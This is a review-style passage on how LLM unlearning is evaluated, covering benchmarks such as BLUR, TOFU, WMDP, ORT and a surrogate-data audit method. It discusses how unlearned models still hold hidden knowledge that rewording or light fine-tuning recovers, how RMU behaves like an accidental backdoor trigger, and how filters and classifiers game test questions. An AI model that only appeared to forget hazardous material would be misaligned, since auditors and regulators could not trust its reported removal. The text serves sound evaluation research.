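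Over the whole test, both methods scored well on retain questions alone but much worse when the prompt also included a forget question, mostly because the models refused the entire prompt. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both cases, but its score on retain questions alone was lower than that of the other two methods.

Separate question sets make this failure likely because a method can get full marks on both by making one decision per prompt. It only has to sort each prompt correctly into "forgotten" or "kept", then refuse the first kind and answer the second. If a prompt paired a question from each set, this method would have to get one half wrong. Training leaves out the same case, since the usual losses change the model's behavior on forget-set text and preserve it on retain-set text, but include no term for a prompt that contains both.

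Much of the same group later turned the idea into a benchmark, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). It puts a forget question in front of a retain question and measures how much of the original model's answer to the retain question the unlearned model still gives. These are some of the ROUGE-L recall scores.

| Benchmark | Method | Retain question alone | After a forget question |
|---|---|---|---|
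| TOFU | Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| TOFU | Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| TOFU | NPO | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Who's Harry Potter | NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Gradient ascent again looks stable on TOFU, but its score had little room to fall. Maini and colleagues got 0.36 from a model that had never seen TOFU's fictional authors.

The other rows are harder to interpret because the paper gives no score for the original model on the paired prompts. In an example from the paper, the original model is asked about Euler's theorem alone and begins with a prime number $p$ and an integer relatively prime to it. When asked a biology question first, it gives a different statement of the theorem, about a product of distinct prime factors. That second answer would also score poorly against the first, even though no unlearning was involved. Some of the fall in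 the table probably has this cause, but measuring how much would require running the original model through the same calculation.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that can't be split in two, such as what the Weasley twins have in common with Merry and Pippin from *The Lord of the Rings*. They asked models that had unlearned Harry Potter these questions, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 5 on what they got right about *The Lord of the Rings*. More than 80% of the replies scored below 3. The researchers again don't report the original model's scores, and one reply they print from that model wrongly claims that the One Ring "is not a physical object". They also concede that there is no agreed standard for a good answer to such questions.

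### A virus among the wrong answers

For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues edited only the retain questions. In each MMLU question, they replaced a random wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget set, and left the right answer in place. If anything, this made the question easier, since a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to, for example, an algebra problem.

RMU's accuracy dropped by 20% on college biology and by 27% across all MMLU subjects, to a level near chance. It rose slightly only on virology, where it had started below chance. A version of RMU with extra training meant to make the unlearning more robust fell below chance in every category.

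These experiments may only show that language-model scores are unstable in general, since merely reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's accuracy. Thaker and colleagues give two replies to this objection. The first is that instability matters more here. In an ordinary test of ability it makes the rankings noisy, but with private data a single wording that extracts the data is a breach. This is a good reply for leaks, but it doesn't apply to the virus experiment, where nothing leaked and the model lost answers it should have kept.

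The other reply is that unlearning makes a model more fragile. When the original model was given the same edited questions, its scores fell by 2% on college biology and 12% overall. Unlearning therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall in biology, but only a little over half of the 27% fall across all subjects. The objection is partly right, and reporting the 27% without the 12% would overstate the damage from unlearning.

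BLUR repeats the experiment using a list of terms from the forget set instead of "SARS-CoV-2". RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent's went from 57.8% to 58.5% and NPO's from 57.5% to 56.8%. Because accuracy barely changed for the other two methods, general brittleness can't explain RMU's loss, and the weakness seems specific to RMU.

The cause may be RMU's training objective, which teaches the model to produce a meaningless vector for forget-set text. A single word from that text can be enough to trigger the vector, even in a question about something else, and later parts of the model then build the answer partly from it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, though here the developer has installed it by accident. The paper proposes adding a little random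 noise to the retain-set activations during unlearning, so that the model learns to tolerate such disturbances.

### Solving the test instead of the problem

A method can also do well because its developers, knowingly or not, built it around the test questions. As an extreme example, Thaker and colleagues built a filter for TOFU that searches the question and the model's answer for the full name of any forgotten author, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. The filter refused every question in the 1% and 5% forget sets and 99.7% of those in the 10% set, where it missed one exchange that contained only a surname. It left the answers to all the retain questions unchanged.

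The model behind the filter is unchanged and retains everything it learned about all 200 authors. The filter works on TOFU because every question-answer pair contains an author's full name, which people often leave out in real conversations. It would still fail on forget quality, TOFU's main score, because a fixed refusal is very different from a retrained model's guess, and the truth ratio is undefined when every answer has zero probability. The filter appears to succeed only if the tester counts refusals and correct answers, as many papers do.

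*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) later found a similar gap in methods that developers had seriously proposed. It compared methods that alter the prompt with methods that fine-tune the model, using the same model and data for both. The word-level scores that developers had reported for the prompt-based methods could greatly overstate the methods' effect, and did not show that forget quality collapsed as the forget set grew.

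ECO's result on WMDP depended on the word "college", which is even less relevant than a name. ECO's developers trained its classifier on WMDP's test questions instead of the research papers that the benchmark supplies as a forget set. The testing software puts a line before each question stating its subject. That line generally contains "college" for MMLU questions, as in "college biology", but not for WMDP questions, and the classifier had learned to use the word to distinguish them. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 37%, which is worse than chance. A new classifier that they trained on some WMDP questions did reasonably well on others, so the approach may still have some promise, although the published score wasn't evidence for it.

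Carelessness explains some of this. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless chatbot replies, has a separate test set, yet some researchers trained and tested on the same questions. But Thaker and colleagues also blame the benchmarks. TOFU lists exactly which records a method has to remove. WMDP supplies documents that may or may not have been in a given model's training data. RWKU, a benchmark about 200 real celebrities, supplies only their names. Developers can only use the test questions to work out what "removing" a celebrity involves, so those questions end up defining the task.

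The vagueness also affects the retain questions. RWKU requires the model to keep its knowledge of closely related subjects, but facts about an actor's films are also facts about his co-stars. None of the methods tested in the original RWKU paper did well at both forgetting the target and keeping related knowledge. WMDP has the same problem with virology. Models unlearned with RMU score near chance on college virology, which is counted as a loss of general knowledge. But if the papers in the forget set teach much college virology, a method that removed their content should lower that score. The benchmark doesn't establish which interpretation is right.

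### The same fact in another format

Unlearning in one format may not carry over to another. An early example is Who's Harry Potter, in which Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books by having it complete sentences from them differently. Thaker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lynch and colleagues, who found that the same model still answered multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter accurately.

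Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried many more variations. They used two methods, RMU and LLMU (a form of gradient ascent), on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and, separately, a collection of Wikipedia articles on biology. Then they rephrased the multiple-choice questions, removed technical terms, added filler text, turned the questions into poems, translated them, or put five solved questions on another subject before them.

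They report in their introduction that accuracy rose by up to 1750%. This figure comes from the Llama 3 model after LLMU, which got 1.0% of the cybersecurity questions right in English and 17.8% in Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score 1% on four-choice questions only if it mostly fails to pick an option, and the researchers had selected versions of the models that scored under 20%. The rise from 1.0% to 17.8% may therefore mean only that the model picked an option more often.

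A less prominent column in the paper gives better evidence, the model's accuracy on only the questions it answered. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure shows that the LLMU model answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi. It got 46.8% of its Farsi answers right, almost the same as the original model's 46.6% in English. Translating the questions avoided many of the refusals, and the underlying knowledge seems intact, unless the model answered only the easier questions.

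RMU looks different on the same measure. Removing technical terms from the cybersecurity questions gave its best result with Llama 3, raising accuracy from 6.0% to 16.4%. But the model got only 27.4% of the questions it answered right, so its answers were probably guesses. A tester who looked only at the relative increases would conclude that both methods had leaked.

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. Its benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people in four formats: plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and questions whose answer the model must spell out character by character. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the spelling questions cover the same facts as the plain ones. Spelling matters because the model handles a word as one or two tokens, and unlearning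 may make those tokens improbable without affecting the single letters.

Ye and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer before and after unlearning, for the forgotten people and for a retain set. The table gives the relative drop for two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Rejection tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the people it should forget.

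| Format | Gradient ascent, forget set | Gradient ascent, retain set | Rejection tuning, forget set | Rejection tuning, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42% | 8% | 58% | 48% |
| Fill in the blank | 49% | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| Multiple choice | 20% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Spelled out | 15% | 4% | 19% | 14% |

Rejection tuning looks like the better method on plain questions alone. Its effect almost disappears in multiple choice, which Ye and colleagues take as their main example of format-dependent forgetting. The drop is nearly as large in every row for people the model should remember. This suggests a worse problem, that the method mostly taught the model to stop answering plain questions about anyone, with very little effect specific to the 200 names.

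Gradient ascent did target the right people, since scores in each format fell at least twice as much on the forget set as on the retain set. But the effect was much weaker when the model had to choose a letter or spell the answer. In multiple choice, this is partly because a model that knows nothing still gives the right option some probability, about 25% if there are four options. The right option's probability fell from 71.5% to 57.2%, which is a fifth of the way to zero but nearly a third of the way to guessing. Spelling has no such floor, and the drop there was even smaller.

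On Mistral 7B too, gradient ascent looks less successful once the retain set is taken into account. It cut the probability of spelled-out answers, the hardest format, by 55% for the people it was meant to make the model forget, but also by 42% for the people it was meant to leave alone.

Ye and colleagues propose a method that targets the person rather than the wording of the question. It edits one layer so that the model's internal representation of Stephen King, for example, turns into that of Donald Trump, and the model then answers questions about King with facts about Trump. On Llama 3, this lowered the probability of correct answers by 71% on plain questions and 60% in fill-in-the-blank sentences, with a loss of no more than 8% on the retain set in any format. Although the method was designed to be independent of format, the drop was only 25% in multiple choice and 29% in spelling.

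### Testing with unseen formats

Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use several question formats and hold back some questions in formats that developers haven't seen. Rejection tuning and a classifier that looks for the word "college" would both do badly on such a test. They also want benchmarks to state exactly which data a method must remove, preferably data that the model learned in fine-tuning, so that it is practical to retrain a model for comparison. The results above suggest that testers should also record the original model's score and a score on the retain set for each new format. Without these, they can't tell a leak from a quirk of the format, or forgetting from general damage.

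Passing such a test would still prove fairly little. Suppose a tester tries 20 formats, drawn at random from all those that users will ever try, and none brings out the forgotten material. The tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of all formats would do so, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. In practice, testers use the formats they can think of rather than a random sample, and developers can train against those formats once a benchmark is public. A model may also reveal the material in response to a question that seems safe if it is sampled repeatedly, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did.

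Doshi and Stickland's results for RMU show the limit of rewording questions. The Llama 3 model answered no more than 16.4% of the cybersecurity questions correctly under any of their rewordings, so a tester with a long list of formats would probably have concluded that unlearning had worked. But after Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on general web text, it scored 46.8%, against 46.6% before unlearning. Ordinary web pages might teach a model a little about computer security, but they are unlikely to have restored its old score almost exactly, so the model must still have had the knowledge when it failed the reworded questions.

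Hu and colleagues saw a weaker version of this with text written to contain none of the answers. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter with NPO, a little training on text about the character raised the overlap between its answers and the original model's from 0.28 to 0.49, while training on placeholder Latin raised it only to 0.29. The overlap measures shared wording, so some of the gain may come from the model writing fluently about Harry Potter again, whether or not the facts are right.

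Thaker and colleagues expect that patching benchmarks one flaw at a time will lead to a repeating cycle of new flaws and new fixes. They prefer methods with a mathematical guarantee, and suggest keeping the word "unlearning" for the removal of specific training data and calling the suppression of a whole topic "censorship" or "alignment". This distinction is close to the one between data-level and knowledge-level requests. A guarantee that the model matches a retrained one would settle only data-level requests.

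## A novel and text derived from it: the surrogate-data test

A model trained on a novel also gets better at predicting text that appears nowhere in the book, such as a new scene with the same characters. Forget-set metrics don't cover such text, and rewording a benchmark question doesn't help because the new version still tests a fact in the forget set. Jia and colleagues therefore built a test that includes such text. They use the same metric to score an unlearned model on both the forget set and a second set of sentences that a model could have learned to predict from it. They argue that for a knowledge-level request, a good metric should give both sets about the same score.

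### The fan-fiction experiment

Jia and colleagues started with fan fiction, stories that readers write about the characters of a published book. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 12 fantasy novels and the fan fiction about them. They then used NPO to remove one novel, which they call Book X, with the other 11 as the retain set. Book X came out after the cut-off date of the model's original training data, so the model learned about it only in fine-tuning. They did not use Harry Potter, the usual choice, because so much English text mentions it that it may not be typical of copyrighted books.

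They scored each sentence of fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, the membership test that averages the log-probabilities of a passage's least likely tokens. They also measured how far each sentence lay from the novel in *embedding space*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A language model produces one for each token at its last layer, and the researchers averaged these over the sentence:

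$$e(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(x), \qquad \text{distance}(x, y) = \left\|e(x) - e(y)\right\|.$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the last-layer vector at token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The distance between two sentences is the straight-line distance between their embeddings. If embeddings had only two numbers, sentences at (1, 2) and (4, 6) would be 5 apart, and the same calculation works for the 4,096 numbers that Llama-3-8B uses. Sentences with similar wording and subject matter are usually close together. To get one distance between a fan-fiction sentence and the whole novel, the researchers found the 100 sentences in the novel nearest to the fan-fiction sentence.

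The Min-K% scores of fan-fiction sentences were clearly correlated with their distance from the novel's own sentences. The farther away a sentence was, the more likely the metric was to classify it as not unlearned. If Min-K% measured only whether the knowledge was gone, this distance should have made no difference.

That is suggestive, but the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which was in neither the forget set nor the retain set. A model retrained without Book X would still have seen those sentences, so a membership test ought to flag them. Text that the model had never seen would make a cleaner comparison. A tester also needs a way to produce such text when no fan fiction exists, as with a collection of virology papers.

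### What a surrogate dataset needs

Jia and colleagues require a surrogate dataset to be natural text that has a real connection to the forget set but lies far from it in embedding space.

They define the connection through learning. If fine-tuning a model on the novel alone makes a sentence outside the novel more probable, the model has generalised from the novel to that sentence, and an unlearning request that goes beyond the novel's exact wording should cover the sentence too. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, likewise hold that a model hasn't unlearned its training examples if an ability it derived from them survives. The requirement of natural text rules out gibberish that happens to get a strange score. Such strings would show a weakness in the metric, but nobody would meet them in practice.

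The distance requirement follows from the fan-fiction result. Sentences close to the novel tend to score as the novel does anyway, so a tester who wants to expose a metric's flaws should use sentences less similar to the novel.

The intended user is an auditor who checks metrics for a regulator. The auditor has full access to the forget set and to the model before and after unlearning, and has enough computing power to fine-tune a model but not to retrain one from scratch. The paper also points out that a developer who can choose which derived sentences to report could cheat by picking the ones that look best forgotten. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this when the developer can't publish the forget set, as with text on biological weapons.

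### Building the surrogate

The procedure, *Proximal Surrogate Generation* (PSG), needs only the forget set and the model before unlearning, so an auditor can build one surrogate and use it to test any number of unlearned versions of that model.

PSG starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set alone. The original model has already trained on that text, so comparing the two shows which sentences become more probable with further training on it. The comparison misses some related sentences, because the original may already predict them so well that more training doesn't make them more probable.

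Next, the original model takes a sentence from the forget set and writes a continuation, which then goes through several rounds of revision. Each round has two parts, the first of which is an automated search for changes that move the text's embedding away from those of the forget set. The search technique comes from research on adversarial prompts, where attackers use it to force a particular harmful reply, but PSG sets no target reply and uses the search only to increase the distance between the embeddings.

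The search can leave the text mangled, so the model then rephrases it. While rephrasing, it draws each token from a mixture of the two models' probabilities,

$$w_{\text{prefer}}\,P_{\theta_f}(\cdot) + w_{\text{likelihood}}\,P_{\theta}(\cdot),$$

where $\theta_f$ is the fine-tuned copy, $\theta$ is the original, the weights add up to one and the copy gets the larger weight. As an invented example, take weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the copy gives the name of a castle in the novel a probability of 0.30 and the original gives it 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.225. The name comes up far more often than it would from the original alone, while the original's share keeps the language fluent.

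After the last round, a candidate has to pass three tests to enter the surrogate dataset.

- Its probability must rise from the original to the fine-tuned copy by more than the first quartile of the rises for the forget set's own sentences.
- Its average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set must be more than 1.5 times the average for a sentence of the forget set itself.
- Its probability under the original model must be above the first quartile for the forget set, which serves as the check on fluency.

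Here is how four invented candidates would fare if those thresholds came to 0.02, 30 and 0.10.

| Candidate | Rise in probability | Distance | Probability under original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 34 | 0.18 | Kept |
| B | 0.05 | 22 | 0.20 | Dropped, too close to the novel |
| C | 0.00 | 41 | 0.25 | Dropped, no sign of a connection |
| D | 0.04 | 38 | 0.03 | Dropped, not fluent |

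By definition, three quarters of the novel's own sentences would pass each of the tests for rising probability and fluency. An average sentence of the novel would fail the distance test. The surrogate therefore consists of text that responds to training on the novel much as the novel does, but differs from a typical sentence of the novel on the distance measure.

Jia and colleagues say a hundred sentences are enough because the surrogate doesn't have to cover everything a model could learn from the forget set. They compare the procedure to a search for counterexamples and describe the sentences as boundary cases. The procedure therefore needs few resources, but a score on the surrogate doesn't estimate how much of the novel's content the model still has.

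Some design choices mattered little. Starting from an empty prompt gave nearly the same scores as starting from the novel's sentences, probably because the revision rounds change the text so much. With an empty prompt, however, some models kept producing the same output. Measuring the angle between embeddings instead of the straight-line distance gave slightly more scattered scores and often a slightly smaller gap.

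### Whether the surrogate is about the novel

So much pushing away from the forget set could take a sentence off topic altogether. Jia and colleagues checked the Book X surrogate for this with software that sorts text into topics.

They first grouped the novel's sentences into topics by the words they contain, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Of the surrogate sentences, 87% fell into the novel's five largest topics. Sentences from another fantasy novel might also fall mostly into these topics, but the paper gives no comparable figure for them, so it is unclear how close a match 87% is.

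BERTopic, which groups text by embeddings instead of words, gave a very different result. It classed 63% of the surrogate sentences as outliers that belonged to none of the novel's topics. The researchers suggest that the push away from the novel in one model's embedding space carried over to the embeddings that BERTopic uses. This explanation seems plausible. If it is correct, the 63% is mainly evidence that the push worked.

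The third check is the most informative because it includes a comparison. The researchers ran BERTopic on the novel and the retain set together, and it assigned 90% of the surrogate sentences to topics made up mostly of sentences from Book X. The other 11 novels contain over 50 times as much text, so sentences about fantasy in general should mostly have been assigned to other topics. The surrogate therefore seems to be about Book X in particular. But a sentence can share a book's topic without stating anything that happens in it, so this doesn't show that each sentence contains knowledge from the novel.

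### Eighteen models and seven metrics

The main experiment applied two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to three models of similar size (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-β) with three forget sets, producing 18 unlearned models.

| Task | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Book X, 0.63 MB | The 11 other novels, 33.85 MB |
| Toxic comments | Reader comments with a toxicity rating of at least 0.5, 38.38 MB | Comments rated 0, 348.42 MB |
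| WMDP-bio | The forget set of WMDP's biology part, 712.96 MB | Wikipedia text, 12.77 MB |

For the novel and the comments, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on the forget set and similar text to imitate a model that had learned the material in training. They skipped this for WMDP-bio because earlier work had found its material in the models' original training data.

The three tasks are quite different. A novel has characters, places and a plot, so it is easy to imagine new sentences that depend on it. Toxic comments come from many writers and have little in common except their tone, so it is harder to say what knowledge a model would derive from them. In practice, the surrogate for the comments is whatever fluent text becomes more probable after training on them.

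Jia and colleagues scored each model with seven metrics. *Likelihood* is computed directly from the model's loss on a sentence, and Min-K% Prob is the test from the fan-fiction experiment. Min-K%++ refines that test by adjusting each token's probability for those of the other tokens the model could have chosen at that point. The *zlib ratio* compares the likelihood with the sentence's size after compression by zlib, a standard program, so that repetitive text doesn't look memorized merely because it is easy to predict.

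The other three metrics look for remaining knowledge that is harder to detect. The memorization metric searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model more likely to reproduce a given sentence, then counts how many tokens of the output match. *Orthogonalization* uses a small part of the forget set to estimate how unlearning changed the model's parameters. It then applies that change back to the model and measures likelihood again to indicate how easily the model could relearn the material. The *logit lens* applies the model's output step to an earlier layer.

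### Reading the standardized difference

These metrics run on different scales, so the researchers report the *standardized mean difference*, also known as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{m_S - m_F}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_S^2 + s_F^2}{2}}.$$

The averages $m_S$ and $m_F$ are the mean scores of the 100 surrogate sentences and of 100 random sentences from the forget set, and $s_S$ and $s_F$ are the standard deviations of those scores. A higher score means less successful unlearning, so $d$ is positive when the surrogate looks less forgotten than the forget set and negative when it looks better forgotten. False assurance would produce a positive $d$.

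Suppose a metric averages 0.30 on the forget set and 0.40 on the surrogate, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both. The means then differ by half a standard deviation, so $d$ is 0.5. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a more intuitive reading, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. If the scores are bell-shaped, that chance is 64% when $d$ is 0.5, compared with 50% for identical groups, so the two sets of scores still overlap a great deal.

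Jia and colleagues treat any difference above 0.5 in size as an inconsistency. This threshold comes from a convention in psychology under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary, and according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, Jacob Cohen, who proposed them, acknowledged this.

To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers drew a new sample of 100 forget-set sentences 100 times and averaged the results. They report that $d$ usually varied by about 0.1 or less between draws. They used the same 100 surrogate sentences each time, so this variation doesn't include chance differences from generating them. Cells at 0.54 and 0.49 are practically the same result, although only one of them counts as an inconsistency.

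### What the 126 cells show

When NPO removed Book X from Llama-3, all seven metrics gave the novel lower scores than the retain set, so they reflected a change in the model. But the surrogate scored higher than the novel on every metric, with differences from 0.90 for Min-K%++ to 2.16 for Min-K%. A difference of 2.16 means that a random surrogate sentence looks less forgotten than a random sentence from the novel about 94% of the time.

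Eighteen models and seven metrics give 126 such comparisons. The paper's headline figure is that 61.1% of them, or 77, exceed 0.5 in size. That figure doesn't show where these comparisons fall or which way the difference runs, so the table below counts both. Each dataset has six comparisons per metric, one for each combination of model and method. "Reversed" marks comparisons where the surrogate looked better forgotten than the forget set.

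| Metric | Novel | Toxic comments | WMDP-bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| zlib ratio | 4 | 2 reversed | 6 reversed |
| Min-K% Prob | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Min-K%++ | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Memorization | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Orthogonalization | 4 | 1 | 3, and 1 reversed |
| Logit lens | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| All metrics, of 42 | 38 | 17 (2 reversed) | 22 (7 reversed) |

Of the 77 cells above the cut-off, 38 come from the novel, which has 42 cells in total. All 38 are in the direction of false assurance. For toxic comments and WMDP-bio together, 39 of 84 cells are above the cut-off, but nine of those are in the opposite direction. Only 30 of the 84 cells, or 36%, therefore fit the paper's claim that the metric makes removal look more complete than it is.

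Across all three datasets, 68 cells (54%) fit that pattern. The headline figure is fair for the claim that metrics treat related text inconsistently, since a reversed difference is also an inconsistency. It is somewhat too high for the claim in the paper's abstract that metrics frequently overestimate success.

Raising the cut-off to 0.8, the conventional mark for a large difference, separates the datasets further. The novel keeps 36 of its 38 cells, while the comments keep only 4 of 17. WMDP-bio keeps 18 of 22, but that includes all seven reversed cells. The evidence is very strong for the novel, mixed for hazardous biology and weak for toxic comments. For Zephyr, the comments give no support, because the only two cells above 0.5 are both reversed.

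The results also differ by metric. Memorization exceeds the cut-off most consistently, in 16 of its 18 cells, and none of its cells are reversed. The zlib ratio accounts for eight of the nine reversed cells. It is the only one of the seven metrics that uses the text's compressed size, which doesn't depend on the model, so a difference in the kind of sentence can shift the score even if unlearning affected both sets equally. Outside the novel, the logit lens does best, with one of 12 cells above the cut-off, and that one is only 0.55.

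Orthogonalization is erratic on WMDP-bio. Its standardized difference is 3.44 for Qwen2.5 after NPO and −4.10 for Llama-3 after RMU, the two largest in magnitude in the experiment. *Meaningful Associations Redux* warns that this kind of measure is unreliable when two groups differ in spread, and values this extreme may reflect the spread as much as the gap between the groups. In any case, their opposite signs make it hard to describe orthogonalization as biased in one direction.

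Perhaps the novel stands out because its content is coherent, so text derived from it is easy to generate and clearly depends on it. But the models in the novel task had also trained on fan fiction about Book X, which none of the unlearning methods was meant to remove, so some of what the surrogate detects may have come from the fan fiction.

### How much depends on the settings

Unlearning involves randomness, so a gap seen in one run could be due to chance. Jia and colleagues repeated the removal of Book X from Llama-3 with NPO four times, changing only the random seed. The surrogate was the same each time, since PSG doesn't use the unlearned model. The gap appeared in all four runs and on all seven metrics. This rules out chance as the explanation in this setting, but the setting was one of those with the largest differences. The repetition doesn't show whether a result of 0.54 in the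 toxic-comments task would recur with other seeds.

The distance threshold matters much more. The researchers varied the multiple from 1 to 2; the main experiment uses 1.5. At 1, where a surrogate sentence only has to be as far from the forget set as an average forget-set sentence is, the differences were generally below 1 and some were near zero. They grew as the multiple rose, for most metrics and for both unlearning methods. A higher threshold also makes PSG slower, because fewer candidates pass.

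This is good evidence for the paper's explanation that the metrics depend on how close a sentence is to the forget set. An auditor would probably have found fewer inconsistencies with the multiple set at 1 and more with it set at 2. The 61.1% therefore describes these metrics under a stress test of a chosen severity, and can't be read as the share of real unlearning reports that are wrong.

The test is only usable with metrics that distinguish the novel to be forgotten from the novels to be kept. This condition became apparent when Jia and colleagues repeated the novel task with a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Unlearning went less well, and the scores for Book X often overlapped with those for the 11 novels in the retain set. The surrogate still differed clearly from Book X on five metrics, but not on orthogonalization or the logit lens, the two metrics on which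 Book X hardly differed from the retain set.

If a metric can't tell removed text from retained text, it doesn't give the forget set a distinctly low score, so comparing that score with the surrogate's is uninformative. The paper gives the extreme case of a metric that labels each sentence forgotten or remembered by tossing a coin. Its scores on the forget set and the surrogate would agree very well, but it would be useless. An auditor should therefore check that a metric separates the forget set from the retain set before comparing its scores on the forget set and the surrogate.

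Jia and colleagues exclude data-level requests, such as the removal of personal information, from the test because the surrogate is built without any of the records that the requester wants removed.

### Literary style as derived content

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) explain in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* that, in EU law, a work can infringe copyright through substantial similarity in narrative voice, character or plot without copying any sentence. They cite the results of Jia and colleagues as part of the problem. They have a language model judge how closely a tested model's output resembles the work on points such as writing style, characters, plot and world-building, rather than generating text similar to the work and scoring the tested model on it.

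Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 models on question-answer pairs from historical Dutch literature in translation increased their output's resemblance to the source texts on all the points relevant to infringement. NPO then reduced the resemblance substantially but left traces of style that the judge could still detect. These findings agree with the surrogate results for Book X, although the measure used here doesn't involve embedding distance.

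However, some of the traces may not have come from the fine-tuning. Instruction-tuned models already showed some resemblance to the works before the researchers fine-tuned them on the corpus, so only resemblance above that starting level could count as a failure to forget. Scharrenberg and Sun also caution that legal experts have not yet validated the link between such scores and infringement.

### Surrogate text as part of the forget set

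If the surrogate contains material that the method missed, Jia and colleagues advise against adding it to the forget set and unlearning again. A hundred boundary cases don't represent everything that a model could derive from a novel, and once the method has trained on them, they no longer work as an independent check. Jia and colleagues compare this to training a model on the examples reserved for checking it. They think the fine-tuned copy from PSG's first step might be more useful to developers than the surrogate sentences, since it contains more of what a model can learn from the forget set, though a single copy is probably not enough.

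A large, varied collection of derived text can itself make a good forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compared three forget sets for removing knowledge of Harry Potter: excerpts from the novels, textbook-style chapters about them that a language model wrote in several stages to make them diverse, and simpler chapters that it wrote in one step. The diverse chapters consistently worked better than the simpler chapters and the excerpts. A developer who used such chapters would be trying to remove more of the target knowledge from the start, but an auditor would still need other text to test whether the method had removed it.

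## What a difference between forget-set and surrogate scores proves

After unlearning, sentences derived from Book X looked less forgotten than the novel itself, and Jia and colleagues conclude from this that the metrics are unreliable. In steps, their argument is:

1. The requester wants the model to lose the knowledge it gained from the forget set, not just the listed text.
2. The surrogate sentences carry knowledge that the model learned from the forget set.
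3. A sound metric would therefore give the surrogate and the forget set about the same score.
4. After unlearning, the two scores differ.
5. So the metric is unreliable.

The forget-set and surrogate scores differ, consistently for the novel and less consistently for toxic comments and hazardous biology. Every other step in the argument can be disputed, and the weakest is the claim that a sound metric would give both sets similar scores.

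### Whether derived text should go

Jia and colleagues argue that an unlearning method should remove more than the forget set. Language models generalise from what they read, they say, so a person who wants harmful or copyrighted material gone usually wants the knowledge derived from it gone too. They give GDPR compliance as an example, which is odd because elsewhere in the paper they exclude personal records from the test.

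Even copyright requests don't always have this aim. MUSE, the benchmark with the BBC articles, also has a Harry Potter part, in which the forget set is the novels and the retain set is text from a fan wiki. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), this split tests whether a model can lose the exact text while keeping related knowledge. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) also describes the aim as preserving what the model knows about the Harry Potter universe. A method that did perfectly on this part of MUSE would forget the novels and still predict new sentences about Hogwarts well. The surrogate test would then show a large difference even though the method had worked as intended.

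An auditor therefore has to find out what the requester wants before running the test. Suppose the requester does want the derived knowledge gone.

### Knowledge or style

A sentence enters the surrogate only if fine-tuning on the novel makes it clearly more probable. Jia and colleagues say this requirement guarantees that the sentence contains knowledge learned from the novel, because fine-tuning would leave the probability of an irrelevant sentence unchanged or lower it.

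But a shared style can also make a sentence more probable. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, each on the books of one author. They used eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and held back one book by each. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on an author's other books predicted that author's held-back book best.

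Recurring characters could explain some of this, since L. Frank Baum wrote a series about Oz. But a model trained on Baum's Oz books also predicted one of his non-Oz books better than a model trained on Ruth Plumly Thompson's Oz books did. The researchers then replaced all the content words with a placeholder, leaving only function words such as "the" and "of". This removed the plot and characters, but the models still learned a recognisable pattern for five of the eight authors.

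All the English in those models' training data came from one author. Llama-3 could already write in the style of a novel, so style probably explains less of its rise, though it is hard to say how much less. A tester could measure this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on a different fantasy novel. If a sentence gains as much from that book as from Book X, the gain isn't evidence of knowledge from Book X. The topic check makes it unlikely that the surrogate is just generic fantasy prose, but it can't rule out a shared style.

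How much this matters depends on the request. Jia and colleagues list authorial style among the things a requester may want removed, and in toxic comments, the tone is most of what there is to remove. But with hazardous biology, a model may still be good at predicting sentences that read like a virology paper without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

Fine-tuning a copy on Book X shows only what a model could learn from the novel. It doesn't show that the original model learned this from the novel, because that model may have picked up the same knowledge somewhere else.

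### The missing comparison

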